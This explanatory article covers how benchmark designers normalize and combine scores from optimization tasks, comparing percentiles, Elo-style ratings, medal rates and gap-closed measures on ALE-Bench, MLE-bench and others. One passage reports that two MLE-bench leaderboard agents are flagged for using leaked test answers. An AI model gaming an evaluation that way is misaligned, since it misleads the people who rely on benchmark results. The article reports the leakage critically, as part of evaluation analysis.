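# Combining scores from different optimization tasks into one benchmark number

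## Why raw task scores cannot simply be averaged

An optimization benchmark is a collection of problems where the goal is to find the best solution possible, rather than a single right answer. One problem may be to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, another to plan a short delivery route, and another to write a fast program for a fixed job. Researchers now use these benchmarks to test AI agents, meaning language models that can write and run code, look at the result and try again. A scoring program checks that each submitted solution obeys the rules of the task, then returns a number.

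*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 156 computer science problems, illustrates its scoring procedure with a packing task. The agent has to write a program that fits a set of block shapes into as small a grid as possible. The scorer runs the program, checks that no shapes overlap or stick out of the grid, and divides the shapes' total area by the grid's area. A human expert's packing filled 87% of its grid, while one by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, filled 47%. Both packings are valid, and their scores can be compared even though nobody knows the densest possible packing.

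The optimum is usually unknown for these tasks. *ALE-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from a series of programming contests on problems such as routing and scheduling, none with a known optimum. *FrontierSmith* (2026), which describes a system for generating open-ended coding problems, goes further and states that at the sizes that matter there is no practical way even to certify that a solution is optimal. Even where the literature records an optimum, an agent may be unable to reach it. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 36 problems mostly from an operations research archive, allows each program ten seconds per problem instance on a single processor, which is too little time to solve most instances exactly.

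An agent's raw score on a task is the number the scorer returns, in the task's own unit. Designers usually also want a suite score, one number per agent for the whole collection, so that they can rank agents on a leaderboard. They typically take the arithmetic mean, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes as the default across GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three widely used collections of language tests. Averaging at least makes sense on MMLU, where every task is a multiple-choice exam and every raw score is the share of questions answered correctly. Optimization tasks have no common unit, and even the direction of improvement varies, since higher scores are better for the radii but worse for the route.

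### Three agents on three tasks

This example uses an invented benchmark with three tasks and three agents, A, B and C. Improvement on each task is measured from a baseline, which is the starting solution or the result of some simple method. Each task also has a best known value, which is the best result on record at a stated date and may not be optimal. A reference value is any fixed value used to scale a task's scores, such as the best known value or an expert's result.

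| Task | Better | Baseline | Best known value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing (sum of radii) | higher | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.30 | 2.46 |
| Routing (distance) | lower | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,080 | 1,018 |
| Runtime (seconds) | lower | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 8 |

People have competed on the same tasks, and their recorded results form the human field. The agents beat these shares of it:

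| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| Routing | 80% | 40% | 83% |
| Runtime | 90% | 100% | 20% |

A and C score nearly the same on packing and routing but differ widely on runtime. B does worse on packing and routing, but its program runs 25 times as fast as A's and 20 times as fast as the previous record.

### What the raw mean does with them

If we add the three raw scores, a higher total doesn't necessarily mean better performance, because a better packing and a worse route both raise it. The usual fix is to flip the sign of every lower-is-better score, as *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) does for response time and length when comparing language models on several metrics. A's mean is then (2.45 − 1,020 − 2.5) / 3, or about −340.0. C gets −341.2 and B gets −359.3, so A leads.

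Routing far outweighs the other two tasks in the average. Before the division by three, B is 57.75 points behind A. It loses 60 points on routing and 0.15 on packing, and gains only 2.4 for a program that runs 25 times as fast. Improving the packing from the baseline to the best known value would add 0.50 points, the same as shortening a 1,200-unit route by half a unit. Cutting the program's running time from the baseline to zero would add only 10 points, and shortening the route by less than 1% would add as much.

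One could live with this if routing really did matter that much more than the rest. But the weight comes from the unit, and someone else could have chosen the unit differently. Here are the same results with the runtime in minutes, seconds and milliseconds:

| Unit of runtime | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minutes | −339.2 | −359.2 | −338.6 | C, A, B |
| seconds | −340.0 | −359.3 | −341.2 | A, C, B |
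| milliseconds | −1,172.5 | −392.6 | −3,005.2 | B, A, C |

Each agent comes first once, depending on the unit of time, although the programs' running times stay the same. A leads when the unit is between roughly 0.04 and 2.7 seconds, B leads when it is shorter, and C leads when it is longer.

A line of algebra shows where this comes from. Let *x* and *y* be two agents' raw scores on task *t*, turned so that larger is better, and let *T* be the number of tasks. The difference between their means is

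$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(x_t - y_t).$$

Now change the unit and the zero point of each task, so that every score *s* on task *t* becomes *a*·*s* + *c*, with *a* positive and both constants specific to the task. The difference becomes

$$D' = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t\,(x_t - y_t).$$

The shifts cancel because both agents receive them, but the factors remain, so a raw mean is a weighted mean whose weights nobody chose. The order of two agents is independent of these weights only if one agent does at least as well as the other on every task. No pair in the example meets this condition. C beats A on packing and routing but loses on runtime, and B beats each of the others only on runtime.

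### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for describing which changes of unit are legitimate comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the changes one can make to all their numbers without losing information. Apart from labels, such as the numbers on football shirts, it distinguishes three kinds of scale.

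| Scale | Permitted change | What stays meaningful | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | which of two results is better | mineral hardness, places in a race |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | also how two differences compare | Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | also how many times larger one result is | length, duration, mass |

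The entry *Measurement in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so the ratio is no longer two. Runtime ratios don't depend on the unit, and C takes 3.2 times as long as A in any unit of time. But if the clock also counted two seconds of start-up for every program, the ratio would drop to about 2.2, while the gap would stay at 5.5 seconds. A raw score that includes an arbitrary constant, such as a bonus that organizers add so that nobody finishes below zero, is on an interval scale at best, so "twice the score" has no meaning.

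The way a lower-is-better score is converted to higher-is-better affects the spacing between results. Negating runtimes and taking their reciprocals produce the same ranking but different gaps. If A, B and C take 2.5, 0.1 and 8 seconds, negation puts A (−2.5) closer to B (−0.1) than to C (−8). As reciprocals, in runs per second, the scores are 0.4, 10 and 0.125, so A is close to C and far from B. The choice of conversion makes a large difference to a mean but none to a method that uses only the order of results.

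Stevens's rules require at least an interval scale for a mean. All three tasks in the example use ratio scales, which meet this requirement, but the raw mean still fails because the rules cover only one scale at a time. They allow averaging several runtimes but don't cover adding a runtime to a distance. The principle behind the rules does cover this case. As Hand (1996) reconstructs it in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, something is wrong if a conclusion depends on which of several equally legitimate ways we use to write down the same facts. Seconds and milliseconds are equally legitimate units for runtime, but switching between them changes who ranks first under the raw mean.

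Critics of Stevens's restrictions replied that statistical procedures make assumptions about distributions, not scale types, and that one can do arithmetic on numbers wherever they came from. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, though the mean is then wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Hand thinks the two sides hold different theories of what measurement is for, with Stevens's side wanting numbers that mirror relations in the world and the critics content with numbers that predict well. A benchmark designer can reasonably side with the critics and treat the suite score as an index defined by the procedure used to compute it. But this does little to justify the raw mean. Specifying seconds as the unit does produce a definite ranking, but the choice of seconds over another unit has nothing to do with how good the agents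 are.

### What a designer has to decide

A suite score depends on three decisions: how to normalize each task's scores, how to combine scores across tasks, and what score to give an agent whose solution is invalid or missing.

Normalizing converts each raw score to a scale meant to be comparable across tasks. The published schemes differ mostly in what they measure against. Mang and colleagues score a solution relative to a trivial baseline and a strong human solution. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has agents tune the settings of 30 machine-learning experiments. Its baseline is a validated starting run, and its reference value is the result reported by the original paper or code repository. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers problems from database tuning to chip layout, where an agent can only propose a candidate and see its value. For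 most of these, the reference is the point that a standard numerical optimizer reaches from the same start with the same number of trials. Sun and colleagues use no baseline and divide the agent's value by the best known one, or the other way round, so that the result never exceeds 1.

All of these remove the unit, since a quotient of two quantities in the same unit has none. Dividing one raw score by another, as Sun and colleagues do, requires a ratio scale, because shifting the zero point changes the result. Dividing one difference by another needs only an interval scale. Both replace the accidental weights with a chosen exchange rate. If the distance from baseline to best known value counts as 1 on every task, then 0.50 of radius, 200 units of distance and 8 seconds are all worth the same. The division can't settle whether these gains are equally hard to achieve or equally useful, and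 the best known values change when someone improves on them. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) is unusually explicit that normalization alone does not guarantee full comparability and that its combined scores are best read as descriptive summaries.

The aggregation rule turns an agent's normalized scores into the suite score. The mean is the usual choice, but Gordienko and colleagues note that a few outlier tasks can dominate it and that it assumes the sizes of score differences are meaningful. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), which compares image models on metrics with incompatible ranges, averages the models' ranks instead. Other designers count the tasks on which an agent reaches some target. The choice of rule can change which agent comes first.

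Any rule for combining scores also weights the tasks, even if the designer never mentions weights. Sun and colleagues average over the instances of each problem and then over the 36 problems, so a problem with many instances counts no more than a problem with few. Huai and colleagues average directly over their 30 tasks, which include seven time-series tasks and two graph-learning tasks, so the time-series category gets three and a half times the weight of the graph-learning category.

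The way a benchmark scores invalid and missing solutions matters, because a 0 means different things on different scales. If a crashed program got 0 on a raw runtime task, it would have the best possible result, 0 seconds. On the scale that Sun and colleagues use, 0 is the lowest score, and they give it for errors, timeouts and solutions that break a constraint. On the scale of Huai and colleagues, 0 means "as good as the baseline" and the lowest score is −1, so a 0 for a crash would put it above a run that made the experiment worse. Huai and colleagues score only complete records that pass an audit. Chen and colleagues are more lenient. They return an invalid candidate to the agent for revision, which does not count against its budget of trials, and if a run stops early, they use its best value so far for the remaining steps.

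The results of Sun and colleagues illustrate how much the scoring of failed instances can matter. Their best agent used FunSearch, a method in which a language model writes and revises programs while an evolutionary search keeps the better ones. It averaged 0.842, against 0.797 for classical solvers that the researchers had picked and tuned by hand. In these averages, a failed instance did not affect an agent's scores on other instances. The researchers also report the share of problems that each method solved without a single failure. No agent got above 0.555 on this measure, while the classical solvers reached 0.611. If one failed instance had reduced the score for the whole problem to zero, no method's average could have exceeded this share, and FunSearch's average would have fallen by at least 0.287.

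## Scoring agents against a field of human competitors

A finished contest leaves a list of results, and a benchmark designer can work out where in that list an agent's solution would have landed. The simplest score of this kind is the percentile, the share of the human field that the agent beats. If *n* people competed on a task and the agent's solution is better than those of *b* of them, then

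$$p = 100\cdot\frac{b}{n},$$

where a tie usually counts as half a win. In the three-agent example the mean percentiles are 83.3 for A, 61.7 for C and 60.0 for B, so A leads by a wide margin. C beats A on packing and routing, but only by 2 and 3 points, and it loses 70 points on runtime.

Percentiles depend only on the order of results, so the unit of runtime no longer affects which agent ranks first. The designer needs neither an optimum nor a baseline. A reader who knows nothing about circle packing can understand "better than 80% of the contestants" more easily than a sum of radii of 2.45. The field also gives a rough measure of difficulty. If it is hard to shorten a route by the last few units, few contestants will have done it, and an agent that does will outrank nearly all of them.

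### How percentiles distort differences

The drawback is that the scores don't reflect how large the differences are. Cutting the runtime from C's 8 seconds to A's 2.5 makes the program 3.2 times as fast and adds 70 points. Cutting it further to B's 0.1 seconds makes it 25 times as fast as A's but adds only 10 points. B would also score 100 with a runtime of 1.9 seconds, because that still beats the record of 2 seconds.

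Under percentile scoring, an improvement is worth as many points as the share of competitors it passes. Percentiles therefore exaggerate small differences where competitors' scores are close together and shrink large ones in the tails. For example, OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and its list of known issues includes three competitions with very little difference between the top score and the median. In these, a tiny change in the raw score can move an agent past half the competitors.

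The score also depends on who entered. Suppose the packing and routing contests had attracted twice as many people, and all the newcomers had finished behind the three agents. B's percentile on each of these tasks would rise from 40 to 70, while C's would rise from 82 and 83 to 91 and 91.5. B's mean would then be 80.0 and C's 67.5, so B would pass C even though no solution had changed.

### Turning a rank into a performance value

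Contest sites have a way of reducing both problems. They use the idea behind Elo ratings, which come from chess, where the difference between two players' numbers gives the probability that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A site that knows how strong its contestants are can ask what level of play would produce a given rank against them. solved.ac's *Arena Rating System*, which covers contests on another programming site, finds this level *X* by solving

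$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+10^{(X-E_i)/400}} = k-1+0.5\,t.$$

Here *E*ᵢ is the expected performance of competitor *i*, *k* is the rank and *t* corrects for ties. Each term on the left is the probability that competitor *i* beats someone who plays at level *X*, so the equation sets the number of people expected to finish ahead of that player equal to the number who did. Weak newcomers now matter much less, because each adds almost nothing to the sum.

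The effect on the tails is easiest to see if all competitors are equally strong, at level *E*. The equation then reduces to

$$X = E + 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{100-p}.$$

With *E* at 1,200, an agent that beats half the field gets 1,200. Beating 90% gives 1,582, beating 99% gives 1,998 and beating 99.9% gives 2,400. Going from 90% to 99% adds 416 points, slightly more than the 382 added by going from 50% to 90%, even though it is a rise of only 9 percentile points rather than 40.

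This changes the leader in the example. Nobody is ahead of B on runtime, so the equation has no finite solution, and a scheme needs a correction or a cap (solved.ac caps the value at 3,400 in its hardest contests). If we count half a person as ahead of B in a field of 1,000 equally strong people, B gets 2,520 on runtime. The mean performances are 1,593 for B, 1,488 for A and 1,299 for C, so B leads, although it came last on mean percentiles. The order of A and B now depends on how many people entered, since A would still lead if the fields had 162 people or fewer.

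### How ALE-Bench gets from raw scores to performance

*ALE-Bench* applies this method to 40 past AtCoder Heuristic Contests, a series run by the Japanese company AtCoder that typically draws around 1,000 people per contest. It begins with a program's scores on a set of hidden test cases. In one contest, for example, the program plans a delivery tour for 50 of 1,000 orders, and a tour that takes time *T* earns 10⁸ / (1000 + *T*) points. Let *s*ᵢ be the program's score on test case *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ the score of contestant *j* on it. The total for the problem usually takes the first of these forms, and in certain contests one of the other two:

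$$\sum_i s_i,\qquad \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\max_j s_{ij}},\qquad \sum_i \frac{\min_j s_{ij}}{s_i}.$$

The maximum and minimum run over all participants, and the last form applies when lower scores are better. Either ratio puts every test case on the same scale, so a few large cases can't decide the total. At least one contest instead adds up the program's rank on each case. Contest organizers therefore have to combine unlike scores even within one task.

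The benchmark then finds the rank that this total would have earned in the original contest and converts the rank to a performance value, which typically lies between 0 and 3,500. AtCoder's own calculation also uses the contestants' ratings, but ALE-Bench approximates it from the rank alone, using the values that the human contestants received and interpolating linearly where ties leave a gap. A program that Sakana AI's ALE-Agent wrote for one contest got a performance of 2,880, equivalent to 5th place, and it also placed 5th on AtCoder's official leaderboard when the researchers submitted it there. The agent took part live in another contest and came 154th, with a performance of 1,915. In fields of about 1,000, these two places are roughly 15 percentile points apart, while the performance values differ by 965 points.

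A suite score can be the plain mean of the problem scores, which ALE-Bench calls the average performance, or a rating of the kind AtCoder publishes for its human contestants.

### Why the rating rewards peaks

AtCoder designed the rating to keep people entering contests. Its user survey, *AHC アンケート* (2024), explains that taking part never lowers a contestant's rating. AtCoder's Codeforces account, atcoder_official, describes the rating in a contest announcement as valuing the best performance over the average one.

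The formula shows how. The programmer siman-man (2023), in *AHC rating calculation*, published a short implementation of the version then in use. Every performance *P* enters the calculation as a hundred values,

$$P - 724.5\,\ln j,\qquad j = 1,\dots,100,$$

so a performance of 2,800 enters as 2,800, 2,298, 2,004, 1,796 and so on. The program pools the values from all contests and sorts them from highest to lowest. If *q*ᵢ is the *i*-th highest, the rating is

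$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{100} r^i q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{100} r^i},\qquad r\approx 0.827,$$

with an adjustment that keeps low ratings positive. The top value carries 17% of the weight, and the top ten together carry 85%. Entering another contest only adds values to the pool, so the *i*-th highest value can rise or stay the same but never fall, and neither can the rating.

An agent with a performance of exactly 1,200 on all 40 problems has an average performance and a rating of 1,200. Raising one result to 2,800 increases the average by 40 points and the rating by about 657, because that one result then fills the nine highest places in the sorted list. Lowering one result to 0 instead reduces the average by 30 points and the rating by less than one.

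AtCoder changed the formula in 2025, and ALE-Bench uses the new version. According to AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System*, performances now count for less as they age, and a short contest held in 2025 counts half as much as a long one. A rating can therefore fall over time, but doing badly in a contest still doesn't lower it.

This makes sense for people, who choose which contests to enter and might otherwise skip those where they expect to do poorly. An agent on a benchmark attempts every problem, so it needs no encouragement to take part. *ALE-Bench* strongly recommends comparing AI systems by average performance and includes the rating mainly so that readers can compare agents with people.

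### Where the two measures disagreed in 2025

The first ALE-Bench results, from 2025, contain several such disagreements. The models are now old, but the scores are still a good test of the method. In the one-shot setting, a model wrote a program and could revise it only if the program failed to run properly. In the refinement setting, the model had up to four hours to improve its program. The researchers also rescored some systems on a subset of ten relatively difficult problems.

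| Setting | System | Average performance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, 40 problems | o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,194 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,373 |
| | o3-high | 1,044 | 1,456 |
| Refinement, 40 problems | o4-mini-high | 1,520 | 2,104 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,352 | 1,960 |
| Refinement, 10 problems | o4-mini-high | 1,411 | 1,386 |
| | ALE-Agent with expert hints | 1,264 | 1,494 |
| | Full ALE-Agent | 1,879 | 2,222 |
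| AtCoder contestants | Human average | 1,260 | 1,414 |

In the one-shot setting, OpenAI's o4-mini-high led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 points on average performance but trailed it by 179 on rating. Gemini reached a performance of 1,600 on two of the 40 problems, while o4-mini-high did not reach it on any. The comparison with people also depended on the measure, as OpenAI's o3-high was 216 points below the average contestant on average performance but 42 points above on rating.

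With four hours of refinement, o4-mini-high's rating put it in the top 11.8% of human contestants, while its average performance put it in the top 22.3%. ALE-Bench compared it with people who had similar ratings (2,050 to 2,150). The model reached a performance of 2,400 on 5.0% of the problems, slightly more often than these people, who did so in 4.0% of their contests. But it reached 1,600 on only 32.5% of the problems, while they did so in 56.2% of their contests. On that measure it was closer to people rated between 1,600 and 1,700. The "top 11.8%" figure therefore describes how good the model's best results were, and would mislead someone trying to predict how it would do on a new problem.

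The ten-problem subset excludes all six problems on which o4-mini-high had reached 2,000. When the researchers rescored the same runs on the subset, o4-mini-high's average performance fell by 109 points and its rating by 718. A version of ALE-Agent with expert hints in its prompts had one result above 2,000 on the subset. Its rating was 108 points higher than o4-mini-high's, although its average performance was 147 points lower.

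The rating can also place an agent lower than its average performance does. The full ALE-Agent was in the top 6.8% by average performance but the top 8.6% by rating. It had only ten results, so the formula had fewer high values to use. Under the 2023 version of the formula, someone with the same performance in all ten contests would have a rating about 83 points below that performance.

Invalid solutions also affect the two measures differently. In the refinement setting, Gemini sometimes submitted programs that took 1.98 seconds against a 2-second limit, and a few exceeded the limit on hidden test cases. Under the contest rules, it then got zero for the whole problem, which lowers the average performance but hardly changes the rating. All these results come from single runs, so the 9-point gap between o4-mini-high and Gemini may well be noise. Luck probably affects the rating more than the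 average, since the rating depends on only a handful of results.

### The current ALE-Bench leaderboard

The 21 March 2026 version of Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) has newer results. Its basic refinement setting takes 15 samples from a model and keeps the response with the median score on 50 local test cases. In the four-hour runs of 2025, the model submitted its best program, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, republishes the leaderboard's results in a chart that shows average performance by default and contest rank as an alternative.

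A lab at Stanford reduces the *ALE-Bench* results of 102 models to whether the judge accepted each program. Several versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 score between 0.995 and 1 on this measure. These scores are weak evidence of optimization ability, since a valid program is accepted even if it beats no competitors.

### Kaggle medals and what they leave out

A medal threshold replaces the percentile with a cutoff. On MLE-bench, an agent gets credit for a competition if its score would have won at least a bronze medal, and the suite score is the share of attempts that earn one. Kaggle sets its cutoffs by the number of teams:

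| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | 10 places |
| 250–999 | 100 places | 50 places | 10 places plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | 10 places plus 0.2% of teams |

In competitions with 250 to 999 teams, the number of medals is fixed at 100, so the share of teams that win one falls from 40% to about 10% as the field grows. An agent that beats 75% of the teams would win a medal in a field of 300, where it would place 76th, but not in a field of 600, where it would place 151st.

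The number of teams in the field can change how agents rank. If 200 teams had competed on each task in the three-agent example, A would have three medals, C two and B one. With 800 teams per task, A and B would have one each and C none. A would earn its medal for 81st place on runtime and B for first place on the same task, but the medal rate counts them equally. It also scores an agent that misses bronze by one place the same as one that comes last.

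The original paper, *MLE-bench*, reported a best medal rate of 16.9%, for OpenAI's o1-preview in an agent program called AIDE. By February 2026, the highest entry on OpenAI's leaderboard was 77.8%, from Disarray, an agent that combines four models. LoongFlow followed with 62.7%, and MLEvolve and PiEvolve both had 61.3%, or 46 medals out of 75 on average. The medal rate alone can't show whether one of these two won more golds or came closer in the competitions it missed. MLEvolve also had half as much time per competition, 12 hours to PiEvolve's 24. PiEvolve's figure includes missing runs counted as failures.

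The entries for Disarray and LoongFlow are marked for known leakage, which means their developers say the agent uses leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files leak the answers or enough information to make a high score easy. Four competitions are worth 5.3 points, so Disarray would still lead comfortably if it lost all of them. LoongFlow leads the next two agents by 1.3 points, the value of one competition, and that lead could easily come from a leak.

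The three crowded competitions matter more on MLE-bench's Lite version, where they are 3 of the 22 competitions and account for 14% of the score. On each of them, a very small difference in raw score can decide whether an agent gets a medal. Upgini, a company that publishes its own leaderboard from the same runs on tabular data, uses a normalized score instead of the medal rate.

### Human fields differ in strength and effort

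A mean percentile counts beating 80% of one field the same as beating 80% of another, even if one field was stronger or had more time. The performance value corrects for how strong the contestants were, but not for how long they worked. The contests behind *ALE-Bench* last either about four hours or one to two weeks, and the agents had at most four hours in both. In the refinement setting, o4-mini-high had an average performance of 1,677 on the short contests and 1,307 on the long ones. Part of that gap may come from harder problems, and part from the extra days the human contestants had.

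The agents had advantages over the human contestants. In four hours, o4-mini-high generated more than 100 programs per problem and the full ALE-Agent about 1,000, which no person could do. They could also use methods that were not available during the older contests, the earliest of which was in March 2021. Human contestants, however, could watch a live leaderboard and sometimes infer from other people's scores which approach worked. So these scores compare the solutions but are a poor measure of how efficiently anyone found them.

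Live contests remove some of these differences, since everyone works on the same new problem over the same hours. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in such a contest in May 2025. Sakana AI has since announced that the agent came first in another contest, ahead of 804 people. Its percentile would have been the same if it had won by a much larger margin.

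MLE-bench has a further difficulty because Kaggle doesn't release its hidden test data. OpenAI therefore splits each competition's public training data into new training and test sets, and compares the agent's score on the new test set with people's scores on the original one. In a speech recognition competition, the new split doesn't keep the training and test speakers separate, so the agent may face an easier test than the human teams did. Where leaderboard scores are close together, even a small difference between the two tests could change whether an agent earns a medal.

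Scoring agents against human competitors requires a contest that people have already entered. AtCoder had held only 49 rated heuristic contests by May 2025, and ALE-Bench uses 40 of them. A designer who writes a new task, or takes one from a research paper, has no human field and must compare agents with something else.

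## Scoring by the gap to the best known value

When a task has no human competitors, a designer can compare an agent with the best solution on record. Three measures do this, and they are easy to confuse because each produces a fraction or a percentage. In the formulas below, *s* is the agent's raw score, *r* is the reference value (here the best known value) and *b* is the baseline, all positive.

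| Measure | Higher is better | Lower is better | Value at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | *s* / *r* | *r* / *s* | 1 |
| Relative gap | (*r* − *s*) / *r* | (*s* − *r*) / *r* | 0 |
| Gap closed | (*s* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*) | (*s* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*) | 1 |

In the three-agent example, A's packing has a sum of radii of 2.45, against a best known value of 2.50 and a baseline of 2.00. Its ratio is 0.98, its relative gap is 2% and its gap closed is 0.90. B's packing, at 2.30, has a ratio of 0.92, a relative gap of 8% and a gap closed of 0.60. Someone who saw only the ratios might think the two packings were about equally good, but B has made only two thirds as much progress from the baseline as A. Here are the results for all three tasks:

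| Task | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | ratio | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.984 |
| | relative gap | 2.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| | gap closed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Routing | ratio | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.982 |
| | relative gap | 2.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| | gap closed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Runtime | ratio | 0.80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| | relative gap | 25% | −95% | 300% |
| | gap closed | 0.9375 | 1.2375 | 0.25 |
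| Mean | ratio | 0.920 | 7.282 | 0.739 |
| | relative gap | 9.7% | −26.3% | 101.1% |
| | gap closed | 0.9125 | 0.8125 | 0.693 |

A leads on mean gap closed, while B leads on the other two measures because of its runtime. B's program scores 20 on the ratio but only 1.24 on gap closed, because the 1.9 seconds it saves beyond the record is small compared with the 8 seconds between the baseline and the record.

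If *g*(*s*) is the agent's relative gap and *g*(*b*) is the baseline's, then

$$\text{gap closed} = 1-\frac{g(s)}{g(b)}.$$

The packing baseline is 20% away from the best known value, so A, with a relative gap of 2%, has closed nine tenths of the distance. The runtime baseline is 400% away, so A has closed slightly more of the distance there, even though its program is 25% slower than the record.

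### A ratio depends on where the scale starts

Suppose every route in the example includes the same 900-unit drive between the depot and the city, and the organizers decide to leave it out. The best known distance drops from 1,000 to 100, A's from 1,020 to 120, and B's from 1,080 to 180. A's ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.83 and B's from 0.93 to 0.56, even though the routes are the same. Gap closed stays at 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B because the 900 units cancel in the subtractions.

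A constant like this can change which agent comes first. If we cap ratios at 1, so that B gets 1 for its runtime, B leads A by 0.949 to 0.920. After the organizers remove the 900 units, A leads B by 0.871 to 0.825.

Ratios also give agents credit for the starting point. An agent that submitted the three baselines unchanged would have ratios of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.20, a mean of 0.61, but it would have closed none of the gap on any task. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means different things on different tasks. It is a sum of radii of 1.25 on packing and a distance of 2,000 on routing, both much worse than the baseline. On runtime it is 4 seconds, which closes three quarters of the gap.

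On a higher-is-better task, the ratio of a score to the best known value is the same as the gap closed from a baseline of 0. That baseline makes sense when a solver really starts at 0, but less sense when any simple method reaches 80% of the best known value.

### Gap closed depends on the baseline

Gap closed needs a second fixed value, and the choice of that value affects how much each task counts. If two agents have raw scores *x* and *y* on task *t*, the difference between their means over *T* tasks is

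$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\frac{x_t-y_t}{r_t-b_t}.$$

Each task now has a weight of 1/(*r* − *b*), which grows without limit as the baseline approaches the reference.

Suppose the packing baseline came from a strong solver and had a sum of radii of 2.49. It would be only 0.01 below the best known value, and the packing scores would be −4 for A, −19 for B and −3 for C. C would then have the highest mean, at −0.61, against −0.72 for A and −5.72 for B. C would beat A because its packing is better by 0.01, even though its program runs 3.2 times as slowly.

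A weak baseline makes every agent look good. If the routing baseline were a random tour of 5,000 units, A would close 99.5% of the gap and B 98%. The difference between them would shrink from 0.30 to 0.015, so routing would hardly affect the ranking. If the packing baseline were also weak, at 0.50, B would lead with a mean of 1.04 to A's 0.97, provided that B's runtime score above 1 counts in full.

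A designer could make a benchmark look nearly solved by choosing poor baselines. Readers can check for this only if the designer publishes the raw scores of the baselines and references along with the results.

### Two measures for the same runs

Huai and colleagues report both gap closed and a ratio for the same runs, so their results show how much the choice of score matters in practice. Their agents have five attempts to improve the settings of each machine-learning experiment. The main score is the gap closed between the starting run and the published result, limited to between −1 and 1.

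The researchers added the limits to reduce the influence of tasks where the starting run is already close to the published result. In the example with a packing baseline of 2.49, the limits would give all three agents −1 on packing and put A back in first place. But packing would then no longer distinguish between the agents.

The secondary score is the mean ratio to the published result. These are some of the results:

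| Agent or method | Mean gap closed | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 69.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.130 | 66.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.112 | 67.8% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.110 | 70.4% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 62.6% |

Random search made the experiments slightly worse on average, yet its mean ratio is only 17 points below the best agent's. Most of each agent's ratio seems to come from the starting run.

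Kimi-2.6 ranks third on the ratio but seventh on gap closed. Much of the drop comes from two graph-learning tasks on which it got −1, the lowest possible score. Those scores took 0.067 off its mean. If it had kept the starting settings on both tasks and scored 0, its mean would have been 0.177, just enough for third place.

The two measures also rank harnesses, the software that connects the model to the experiment, differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher mean gap closed with the benchmark's own harness than with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program (0.407 against 0.332), but a lower ratio (79.5% against 82.2%). GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern when the benchmark's harness is compared with OpenAI's Codex. Each figure comes from a single run, so these differences may be noise.

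Such a disagreement can arise without any noise. Suppose two tasks each have a published accuracy of 80%, and the starting runs score 20% on the first and 78% on the second. One agent raises the first task to 50% and leaves the second unchanged, so its mean gap closed is 0.25 and its mean ratio to the published accuracy is 0.80. Another agent leaves the first task unchanged and raises the second to 80%, so its mean gap closed is 0.50 and its mean ratio is 0.625. The agent that gained 2 points scores higher on gap closed than the one that gained 30, because the 2-point gap on the second task counts as much as the 60-point gap on the first.

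The score also depends on the amount of training. In the main tests, each run used about 10% of the original experiment's training budget. Huai and colleagues also tested three agents with the full budget, rerunning the starting settings to get a new baseline. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B's mean ratio rose from 64.1% to 78.6%, although the share of tasks on which it beat the baseline fell from 54.4% to 50.0%. Longer training probably improved the starting runs as well, and that improvement counts toward the agent's ratio.

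A score of 0.5 on this benchmark means the agent got halfway from the starting run to the published result. The definition is the same on every task, but the amount of progress a 0.5 represents depends on how good the starting settings were.

### Placing the best human method at one half

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the scale with several human-designed methods instead of a single starting run. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer. Each task has at least three existing methods as baselines. On each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, which leaves the upper half of the scale for results that beat every baseline.

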